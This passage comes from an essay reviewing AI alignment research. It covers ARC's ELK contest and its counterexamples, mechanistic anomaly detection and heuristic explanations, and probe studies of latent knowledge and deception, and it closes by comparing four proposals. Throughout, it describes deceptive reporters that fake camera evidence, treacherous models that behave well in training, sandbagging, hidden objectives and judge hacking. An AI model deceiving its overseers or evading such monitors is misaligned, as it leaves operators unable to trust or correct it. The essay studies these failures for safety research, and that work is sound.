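The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered money to anyone who could do better. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal won at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample described so far. It could win $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of February 2022. It gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, $274,000 in all, but no proposal won $50,000.

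One popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI system could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's activations. Honest answers should be useful because they contain information about the world. But a reporter could also pass on information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Some entrants limited the reporter to short answers and required them to be consistent. The breaker could defeat these versions only by assuming that enough unchecked details remained to carry an efficient code. ARC counted this as a new pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes for these proposals.

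Other entrants noticed that the simulator's answers change abruptly. For example, in a series of attempted thefts, a screen showing a film of the room might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on the video. The translator's answers are much the same for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator's switch from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden changes would catch this, provided that similar situations produce similar activations in the predictor, which they might not. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, and then an honest reporter's answers will change abruptly too.

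The table gives some of the other ideas, with ARC's counterexamples.

| Idea | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations | The reporter uses the activations as random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalise a reporter whose workings help another model to predict people | The reporter contains a scrambled simulator that no other model can make use of |
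| Compress the activations so that they answer questions but don't reveal the video | The compressed version records what a person would believe |
| Alter the activations to change one answer, rerun the predictor, and check that the other answers still make sense | The alteration plants a signal telling the reporter which story to act out |
| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The predictor describes an invented scene, such as a computer in the corner running a program whose output it needs |

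Some refutations were tentative. One entrant proposed training a model in reverse, to produce the predictor's activations from a question and its answer. The reasoning was that going straight from "diamond" to the activations for a diamond should be simpler than working out every situation in which a person would say "diamond". The entrant argued in the comments that nobody had a counterexample to this. A reply described a model that treats the human answer as correct until it has generated signs of hidden tampering, and then stops doing so. The person who replied admitted that this counterexample was not yet formally described, and that the proposal was harder to break than some others.

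No single entry seems to have changed the view of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It reported that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. Asked for ARC's current opinion, Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not turned up a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

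The failure of 197 proposals is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. Entrants had about six weeks, and the post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explained that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. The proposals' overlap with ARC's own ideas suggests that the report had not missed an easy solution, though entrants had presumably read the report and may have approached the problem the same way.

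### Whether the standard is too strict

One reader of the results thought ARC's standard ruled out the most promising solutions. Many different models fit the same training data, so a developer has to build in some structure that favours the right one, and no structure can do this for every model a breaker might imagine. Xu had said ARC would keep working on the full problem until it found a fundamental reason the problem could not be solved.

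Christiano and colleagues explained in the report why they focused on the worst case. They feared that a method that works for systems about as capable as people could break down soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it. They could also test many methods on paper in the time it takes to build one. They thought a worst-case solution might even be easier to find than a practical one, because researchers could work with simple examples and wouldn't have to wait for experiments.

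In an exchange about the scrambled simulator, the two sides were discussing quite different things. An entrant pointed out that the strongest known ways of scrambling a program require absurd amounts of computing resources. In 2017 it took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to scramble a program that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. The reply was that scrambling multiplies the resources a program needs by a constant factor, while the breaker can make the gap between simulator and translator as large as they like. The entrant accepted this as a counterexample under the rules, but still expected that in practice one network could learn to read another.

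In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, another reader asked whether a counterexample would still count if someone proved it exponentially unlikely. In the report, Christiano and colleagues let a builder argue that a scenario is implausible, but they also wrote that a method must not fail in any possible case, however unlikely. Such a proof would satisfy almost any developer, so a standard that rejected it would be too strict for deciding which methods to use.

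### Whether training would find the translator anyway

A more basic objection is that ordinary training may produce the translator without any help. The predictor already represents the diamond somewhere, and reading that representation may be the easiest thing for a reporter to learn. Christiano and colleagues called such optimistic stories plausible, and the Alignment Research Center said that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". But they argued that nobody knew enough to rely on ordinary training. Researchers could recognise only some of what happens inside a large language model, and more capable models might become harder to understand.

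A common optimistic argument is that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because at each step a small correction to the translator is easier than building a simulator from nothing. Some contest entries turned this argument into a method that trains a series of ever stronger predictors and adapts a reporter to each in turn. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns a second, quite different way of predicting the world, as someone might learn to think about the Game of Life in terms of moving objects instead of cells. The translator for the old way doesn't help with the new one. If translation is complicated enough, adding a simulator for the new part is easier than extending the translator to cover it.

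This shows only that honesty could fail to carry over. Christiano and colleagues also considered that people might rely on weaker, well-supervised systems until those systems had helped to solve the problem. They thought their theory was useful either way, because experimenters could learn from it which failures to look for. If they were suddenly given a powerful model, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject any plan if even one reporter flagged tampering. They expected this approach to fail once a model was running its own searches and learning processes internally. Later experiments with real models can provide better evidence than the report could of how often training produces the translator.

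### A record that starts with the failures

The number of known failures is less informative for ELK than for the other proposals. Debate's most serious counterexample came two years after the proposal, while the ELK report included one for every method when it was published. Unlike RAND's early estimators, ARC identified the missing steps in its plans when it published them. The failure count would therefore make ELK look weak from the start, and is little help in judging whether it got worse.

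Counting the counterexamples also overstates the number of separate difficulties, because most of them rest on the same assumptions: the predictor is enormously larger than people's own model of the world, translating between the two is complicated, and human beliefs are comparatively easy to simulate. Most of the counterexamples would no longer apply if real networks didn't fit these assumptions, but if they do, repairing one method at a time won't help much, as the contest entrants found.

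Forecasts are a better measure, and the report is unusual in including some. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change how the problem looked. Xu's estimate a few months later was lower, at one in three, but the co-authors disagreed from the beginning, so confidence may not have fallen. Neither estimate suggests that the failures had surprised them.

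Christiano and his two co-authors were optimistic elsewhere in the report, expecting to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem was hard. They also noted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had been interested in much the same problem long before them. A forecast from the outside view would have started from those earlier years, when nobody had solved it. They took the inside view instead, basing their forecast on how quickly their own game of builder and breaker had been going, even though the game consisted of looking for failures.

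## After the ELK report: the search for explanations of what a model does

Entrants in the ELK contest proposed ways to train an honest reporter, and for each one ARC could describe a situation in which it failed. ARC's next plan, which did not use a reporter, was to find a mathematical explanation of why a model behaves well in training. A computer could then check whether a later instance of good behaviour had the same explanation, without anyone having to translate the model's concepts into human ones.

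### Two uses for an explanation

The vault's owners would collect many episodes in which the cameras kept showing the diamond and nobody, they are sure, had touched the cameras. While they train the model, a second search process builds an explanation of why the picture comes out that way. The diamond really was there in all these episodes, so the explanation depends on that fact, even if no part of it is labeled "diamond". Later the AI proposes a plan that will also produce a picture of a diamond. If the model's internal calculations no longer fit the explanation, the picture may have a different cause, such as a fake image, and the owners can reject the plan. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It might also catch a model that behaved well throughout training and then acted against its operators at the first good opportunity.

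Low probability estimation, the other use, deals with failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose developers have a slow but reliable program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and they want to know how often the model will produce one. If the answer is once in a billion runs, they would have to run the model billions of times to find out. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowing a model's structure could help. In its example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million, so the overall chance is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this from outputs alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but developers who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total. They could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if it had never caused a catastrophe.

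ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the model and just as incomprehensible, and wants an algorithm that can use it without people having to read it. Most other research on the inner workings of neural networks aims for a partial understanding that people can follow.

### Arguments that fall short of proof

Proving anything useful about a large network's behaviour is usually hopeless, so ARC looks for heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without making it certain. The standard example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, the probability that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many twin primes.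 The sum up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

The true count is 8,169. The prediction is too low because the two events are not independent. If n is odd, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Allowing for this and for similar effects of 3, 5, 7 and so on multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, to about 8,250. So a new consideration can change the answer a heuristic argument gives, but it can't change the conclusion of a valid proof. Mathematicians have formal languages for writing proofs, but nobody has one for heuristic arguments.

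ARC also needs such arguments to exist. It relies on the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to the principle, if a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely under a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. For example, if a large circuit that seems to shuffle its inputs at random turned out to return every input unchanged, ARC would expect something in the circuit's design to explain it.

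The evidence for the principle comes mostly from mathematics and physics, where people have nearly always managed to explain surprising results eventually. ARC's researchers looked through famous theorems and conjectures and usually found a short heuristic argument for each. One exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but the researchers could not find a simple reason why.

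### A departing researcher's objections

That exception comes from David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), the first of three posts about the plan. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. ARC supported him in writing the posts. He found the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible, and worried much more about facts that have no explanation inside the model.

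A language model asked to continue a text that ends in "Barack" writes "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the events that led to it, but the model doesn't contain that history, only the pattern that one word usually follows the other in its training data. ARC called such facts empirical regularities and accepted that an explanation would have to take them as given. The danger is that someone could also treat the model's behaving nicely whenever people ask it to as a regularity in the data that needs no further explanation. That explanation would not reveal whether the model is only pretending.

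ARC hoped to avoid drawing an exact line by scoring explanations on how much they accounted for, and letting the search use a limited amount of computation on whatever mattered most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity is better by most standards, so a search for good explanations might use up its computation working out Newton's theory of gravity before it reached the parts of the model that matter for deception. The search should explain only what the model understands, but Matolcsi didn't know how to define that for a network.

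Much of a model's success also depends on things outside it, such as a program it runs or people it hires. We explain why a shop's shelves are full by saying that the staff are competent and want to keep them full, and any short explanation of a world full of agents has to include steps like that. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the pictures equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or the diamond was stolen and the pictures were faked.

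Mechanistic anomaly detection also risked false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the AI defeats it with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the method could raise a false alarm. Others at ARC expected only outlandish events to cause such errors, while Matolcsi thought a new type of drill might be enough. Defining "the usual reason" more broadly would reduce false alarms, but the method could then miss a treacherous model. Such a model does whatever helps it gain power, which may also be why it behaved well in training, so its betrayal could count as happening for the usual reason.

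ARC had an idea for telling the robot swarm from a fake picture. If half the steps of an honest plan are deleted, the cameras may show an empty pedestal, but they will agree with one another. If half the steps of a plan to fake the pictures are deleted, one camera may show the diamond while another doesn't. Developers could have the predictor work out what would happen if the AI took only some of its actions, and reject any plan that could lead to inconsistent pictures. Matolcsi thought this clever, but raised a case ARC had no answer to, in which an honest AI protects the cameras from a robber. If half of the AI's actions are deleted, the robber gets to some of the cameras, the pictures disagree, and developers reject the honest plan.

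An estimator's error can be larger than the small probability it is estimating. An estimator that is accurate to within one in a million can't distinguish a failure with a chance of one in a billion from one that never happens. If a model misbehaves only after a particular signal, the estimator must also estimate how often that signal will appear after release, which depends on the outside world.

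The search also poses a practical difficulty, because it has to build its explanation while the model trains, starting with the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A company that only wanted to refine an existing model might have to train a new one from scratch.

### What ARC conceded and what it changed

One ARC researcher replied under the post that false alarms, estimates lost in the noise and empirical regularities were the most serious objections. The researcher thought the best reason to do the work was a more limited aim, to develop a theory of heuristic arguments that could be applied convincingly to neural networks. The researcher said such a theory would probably be useful for something, even if neither of the two planned uses worked out. Matolcsi asked for an example of a use that didn't depend on solving the problem of empirical regularities.

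After more thought and discussion with others, the researcher conceded that every realistic alignment application would face the problem of regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data. The only exception they found was estimating a precisely defined failure on precisely defined inputs, which they didn't find compelling. They still preferred to work out what an explanation is first, because that would make the problem easier to state.

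In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC wrote a longer reply. The writer recalled that in 2025 ARC still expected to treat some facts of logic as regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. If that could be accepted without explanation, so could a model's honesty. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For example, it should be possible to work out how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing many games. Only facts about data from an unknown source may go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest set of such facts that suffices. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible search would adopt it as a starting assumption.

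The reply also dropped the idea of dividing effort between questions. Instead, a model with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, which should help answer typical questions about the model. The estimator would handle the many unimportant details by computing for longer. Somebody would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to model. The writer was confident that ARC could do this, but based that confidence on reasoning rather than a working method.

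These changes answer the objection about gravity fairly well, since the explanation no longer has to be the deepest one available. They also make the plan more demanding, as the writer acknowledged, because ARC must now explain all the structure in a model instead of selected parts. But ARC can now test the plan in settings that involve no real-world data, and if the plan fails there, ARC can't attribute the failure to facts that have no explanation. Matolcsi thanked the writer for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

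### Competing with random samples

By then ARC had set itself a standard that anyone could check. The ordinary way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle, which ARC introduced in 2025, is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well in about the same computing time, given the network's weights and an explanation at most a fixed multiple of their length. ARC has not managed to define "mechanistic" formally.

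Suppose the simplest argument about a network suggests that its average output is zero, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. A person relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator can use the hundred results only for those hundred inputs. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, its estimate is 100/2ⁿ, unless the explanation includes a reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. This caution matters because a deceptive model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

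The principle as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In the version that matters in practice, the explanation must also take no longer to find than the network took to train. Finding the explanation would roughly double a developer's training costs.

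ARC solved several small cases in 2025, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies a whole set of random conditions. The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every result. The MLPs in the study had random weights, as networks do before training.

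The method never runs the network on an input. It starts from a statistical description of all possible inputs and works out the corresponding description for each layer in turn. The description consists of cumulants: the averages, then the variances and correlations, then higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders makes the answer more accurate but takes more work. For a network of width n and a target squared error of ε², the computing times grow as follows:

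- random samples: n²/ε²
- the new method: n/ε²

Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error and a certain class of functions between the layers. They also tested networks of width 256. Their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most orders did worse than sampling.

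The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30 percent. A set of 5,695 samples would usually contain no such event. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes earlier methods that also used a network's internals to estimate small probabilities more accurately than plain sampling.

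### Deep networks and trained networks

The clearest weakness of ARC's methods is that they break down as networks get deeper, as ARC said when it announced a contest for better estimates. ARC and the contest company AIcrowd offered at least $100,000 in prizes, and the first phase used networks with 32 hidden layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model, found that refined forms of sampling led the published entries. In one entrant's measurements, the advantage of a version of ARC's method over plain sampling fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32.

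This is a setback, but it doesn't refute the principle, which only requires that some mechanistic method exists. The top contestants on the leaderboard had errors around a hundred times smaller than those of the published entries, but they didn't explain their methods. It was unclear from the survey whether they had found a new technique or had partly matched random errors in the contest's own reference answers. For the second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified wider and shallower networks, with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers. Submissions closed in October 2026.

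Training is a bigger obstacle than depth. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the much harder inductive step is to keep an explanation up to date as training changes the weights. In a random network the low-order cumulants contain nearly everything that matters, but training can make some high-order ones important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suspect this was because their guarantees hold only for random weights.

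It might also be impossible to recover a network's structure once training is finished. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If training could do this to a model's weights, no analysis of the finished weights would explain how the model works. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record structure as it appears.

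In a 2026 overview, Mike Winer of ARC wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an explanation has to describe learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. ARC had mostly put off work on mechanistic anomaly detection because nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic.

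Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds a network that solves mathematics problems, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find an explanation of why the network solves them. Christiano writes that, at present, the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves problems of a certain kind is to run it and count.

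### Probes for what a model knows

Other researchers tried to read knowledge out of trained language models directly. They mostly used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The best-known early attempt was *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which needed no correct answers for training. The team wrote each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. The probe minimised:

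(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalises it for calling both versions equally likely. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. It also stayed accurate when the team prompted a model to give wrong answers.

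*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test, not just truth. For example, a probe could treat "yes" as true for every question that mentions an animal and "no" as true for all the rest. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, but useless. When the team added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the probes often learned to detect the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned to report her opinion. This second result is a small version of the human simulator, the reporter that says what a person would believe.

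Training a probe on known answers avoids the problem of irrelevant words, but the probe may not work where nobody knows the answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. The team trained probes on text without Bob, where the models were truthful, and applied them to text with Bob. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones. The model's own score dropped when Bob appeared, and the best probe recovered 89 percent of that drop, or 75 percent on questions harder than those it had trained on.

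Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection that looked for statistically unusual activations and didn't involve an explanation in ARC's sense. It gave a randomly chosen untruthful case a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bob's presence was the only important difference between the two kinds of case, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle the honest surprises that worried Matolcsi.

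*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a problem closer to the ELK report's vault example. It contains four sets of text problems in which several measurements can all look good, either because the outcome was good or because someone interfered with the measurements. The paper's detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible score.

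By 2025, researchers were testing larger models in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested them in situations where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

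Probes are not always necessary. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Writing the first few words of a model's answer and letting it continue was one of the most effective ways to uncover the fact. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model that had secretly learned to do whatever it believed its reward system favoured. Three teams discovered this, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not.

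### Whether real models have been easier than the worst case

In most of the ELK report's counterexamples, translating a model's knowledge into human terms is complicated. In the quirky models, however, probes that took a weighted sum of activations usually separated true statements from false ones, even when the model was giving wrong answers. The probes did much better than the report's worst case would suggest if it were taken as a prediction.

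But the researchers had to know the right answers to score the probes, so the tests cover only things that people can find out. As with the vault's reporters, such questions can't distinguish a probe that reports what the model knows from one that reports what a well-informed person would say. The drop from 89 to 75 percent on harder questions is a small cause for concern, because a developer who relies on a probe will ask it harder questions than any it was trained on.

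Researchers had also trained or prompted most of these models to lie, often in response to an obvious cue. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might represent its deception differently. Developers have good reason to use probes now as one check among several. ARC wants a method that would still work if the probes stopped working, but so far it can explain only untrained networks.

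## How the four records compare, and whether they are a fair sample

All four proposals have changed a great deal since they were first published. The table compares each original version with its state in late 2026, leaving out failures that researchers have since repaired.

| Proposal | Serious failures still unrepaired | Assumptions added | Range covered | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
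| Utility indifference (2010) | More: the formula gives an agent no reason to keep its button working | Many, some very strong, such as an accurate learned measure of deference | Mixed: the requirements grew, but most results hold only in small settings | Researchers are training small models with a successor to the formula |
| Iterated amplification (2018) | More: a tree of human judgements never produces some of what a model knows | Two large ones, informed oversight and reliability | Much narrower: from anything a vast team could work out to what the model can already do | Set aside as a complete solution, though parts survive in other methods |
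| Debate (2018) | More, but fewer than in 2020: honest arguments lose if they are delicate, and critics learn to hack the judge | Many, mostly more believable than the original ones | Narrower: from PSPACE to questions with stable arguments | Google DeepMind has trained models with it on mathematics |
| ELK (2021) | Unchanged: every training method in the original report has a counterexample | A few, for ARC's newer plan, such as that explanations are not too hard to find | Same ambition, but ARC's results cover only untrained networks | Active theory, with probes as a partial check |

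Utility indifference and amplification clearly look worse than they did at first. The prospects for debate got much worse in 2020 and have since partly recovered, while those for ELK have barely changed.

ELK had little room to get worse because the report that introduced it included counterexamples to its methods. Debate recovered partly because people could state its main fault mathematically. Once Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, complexity theorists could look for a repair without running more debate experiments. Nobody found a similar way to state the main doubt about amplification, which is whether people can split hard problems into parts, and Christiano and Ought moved on to other work before anyone tested it properly. Utility indifference looks worse partly because Soares and colleagues demanded more of it than Armstrong had.

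The table omits the authors' own odds of success because only the ELK report gives any. Christiano also gave a broader estimate in 2021, a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding some alignment strategy for which he could tell no plausible story of failure. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November podcast interview, the host summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). These estimates concern different events, so the later one doesn't show that he lost confidence. Irving, who co-invented debate, is still hopeful about the wider problem. When Yudkowsky suggested at a conference in August 2026 that aligning superhuman AI was beyond current human institutions, Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of the event.

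### When the difficulties appeared

The most damaging conceptual problem with each proposal came in the first third of its history. Utility indifference was five years into its sixteen-year history when someone showed that the correction makes an agent neglect its shutdown button. Christiano described inaccessible information two years after the amplification paper. He and Barnes reported obfuscated arguments about two and a half years after the debate paper, and ELK's problems appeared in the ELK report itself. Most of the bad news about the pioneer plants also came early.

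This suggests a pattern, but four cases can't establish one, and choosing the "most damaging" problem requires hindsight. Amplification's later record is also sparse mainly because people stopped working on it.

Much of the later theory stated known difficulties exactly. For debate, the obfuscated arguments of 2020 led to the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved in 2026, and Thornley's theorems similarly made the difficulty of shutdown exact. An exact statement shows people which assumption they might drop, even if it doesn't make the problem easier by itself. Thornley's own proposal drops one of the assumptions in his theorems. Christiano expected this kind of progress. He pointed out that early cryptographers also worked by telling stories about how someone could learn a secret, and that those stories gradually became precise definitions.

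Other work moved the difficulty somewhere else. Amplification's translation problem became ELK, and ELK became ARC's search for explanations. ARC's 2026 overview says that nobody knew how to approach one part of this search, dealing with real-world data, but that within a few months it had become a set of bounded technical questions that ARC hadn't got round to. ARC also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants, which the overview describes as the most neglected part of the plan. The definition has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think the world is good. This is very close to the worry about manipulated ratings that amplification started from in 2018.

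Debate is the main exception to the pattern of serious problems appearing early. The critic that bluffs and shouts at the judge became a serious problem eight years after the first paper, when teams used debate in long training runs. More faults of this kind may appear if the other proposals are also used in long training runs.

### Where the comparison with construction projects breaks down

The comparison with RAND's estimates fits best for the proposals' early versions. All four proposals were the first of their kind, and those versions left a lot undefined. The amplification paper, for example, didn't specify how a person should split a hard question. RAND's estimates were least accurate for vague plans for immature technology.

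But an alignment proposal has no budget or delivery date to overrun, and no fixed specification. A firm that orders a refinery decides beforehand how much fuel the plant should produce, while alignment researchers often discover the requirements as they work. For example, Armstrong's single condition for a shutdown button grew to five.

The similar projects used in an outside view are also things that people know how to build. One reader of Christiano's 2021 account of his research made this point with bridges, writing that most physically possible designs would fall down, yet anyone could keep winning money by betting that real bridges will stay up. Another reader answered that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for alignment. A planner can use Flyvbjerg's figures to estimate how much more a railway is likely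 to cost, but not to find out whether railways are possible.

The cost of a flaw also depends on when it is found. If engineers discover that a vessel needs a more expensive alloy after they have installed it, they have to tear it out and build another. When three theorists found an error in the main theorem about prover-estimator debate, the fix was a correction to the paper. The prizes for the whole ELK contest would have covered only a small part of the cost of a refinery. A list of flaws that would be disastrous on a building site may therefore mean, when the flaws are found on paper, that researchers learned a lot for little money.

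Little had been spent when these flaws were found, so most of the spending is still to come. Christiano expected practical work to cost orders of magnitude more than theory, even if someone found a really good algorithm on paper. Developers would still have to write and debug the code, collect data, and measure whether the safe version costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as the ordinary one. On RAND's scale, nearly everything in the four records belongs to stage 0, when a plant is still in research and development. A proposal that holds up on paper could still exceed its cost estimate during later development, as ordinary projects can.

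### A way of working that collects failures

Much of the record comes from a method that Christiano described in 2021. He alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. In a failure story, the algorithm either produces an AI that deceives its operators and resists correction, or costs so much that developers would use something else. He adds details to the story and drops it if it contradicts something he knows about the world. Once he is convinced that someone could fill in the remaining details, he looks for a better algorithm.

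Christiano's three main examples form a sequence. Training on human feedback fails through the kind of camera trick that the ELK report later used, and amplification fails on inaccessible information. Imitative generalisation was meant to fix amplification's problem, so a story in which it fails has to be stranger. In Christiano's story, the description covers the world atom by atom, including the computer that stores the video. It predicts the video perfectly, and adding a line about which atoms make up a person would only make it longer.

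He then noticed that this story was impossible, because a computer can't run a complete simulation of a world that contains that computer. This saved the algorithm only briefly, because a model could still represent the world in terms that are simpler than atoms but just as alien to people, and the same problem would return.

Another reader recognised the procedure as a form of counterexample-guided search, which programmers use to find code that works for every input. Both are attempts to show that there is a proposal that works in every situation:

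∃ proposal ∀ situation: the proposal is safe in that situation

Checking every proposal against every situation would take too long, so the search keeps a short list of difficult situations. It finds a proposal that handles everything on the list, looks for a new situation that breaks that proposal, adds the situation to the list, and repeats.

Suppose a programmer wants a formula for the size of a number x, ignoring its sign. The formula "x" fails for −2, and "−x" works for −2 but fails for 3. The third attempt, "whichever of x and −x is larger", always works. Now suppose the programmer wants a whole number larger than every other whole number, which is impossible. They try 10, which fails because 11 is larger, and then 12, which fails because 13 is larger. Both searches fail on their first two attempts, although the first succeeds on its third and the second never will.

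Failures still carry some information, depending on how much the searcher expected from each idea. Suppose someone gives a problem a 50 percent chance of having a solution and thinks that, if it has one, each new idea has a 10 percent chance of being it. After ten ideas have failed, the chance that the problem has a solution is:

(0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 26 percent

If they had given each idea only a 2 percent chance, the answer would be about 45 percent. A researcher who expects nearly every idea to fail can therefore see many fail and remain almost as hopeful as before.

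The method works well in programming partly because a computer can sometimes prove that no counterexample is left, which ends the search. In alignment, Christiano has to rely on people's imagination. He also sets a low bar for stories of how a proposal could fail, since he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Rohin Shah, who had defended amplification against Wentworth, objected that one story always seems to be available, namely that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how they will work in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story has to explain how the model is thinking and why this leads it to do harm, but he agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes judgement. If Shah is right, no proposal can pass, and failing would tell us little about any of them.

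Some results would still count as good news. The best would be a precise algorithm for which people had tried for years to describe a plausible failure, without success. A more modest sign would be failure stories that keep getting harder to believe. By that measure, Christiano's three examples show progress, since he called the last one more exotic than the others. He also counted it as a kind of victory if the stories could be combined to explain why alignment is impossible, or which extra assumption would make it possible. The lower bound for debate comes close to such an explanation, so for someone working this way it is one of the best results in the record, even though it makes debate look worse in the table.

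The method doesn't explain everything in the table. Utility indifference came from other researchers, and the teams that found judge hacking were trying to make debate work.

### What the sample leaves out

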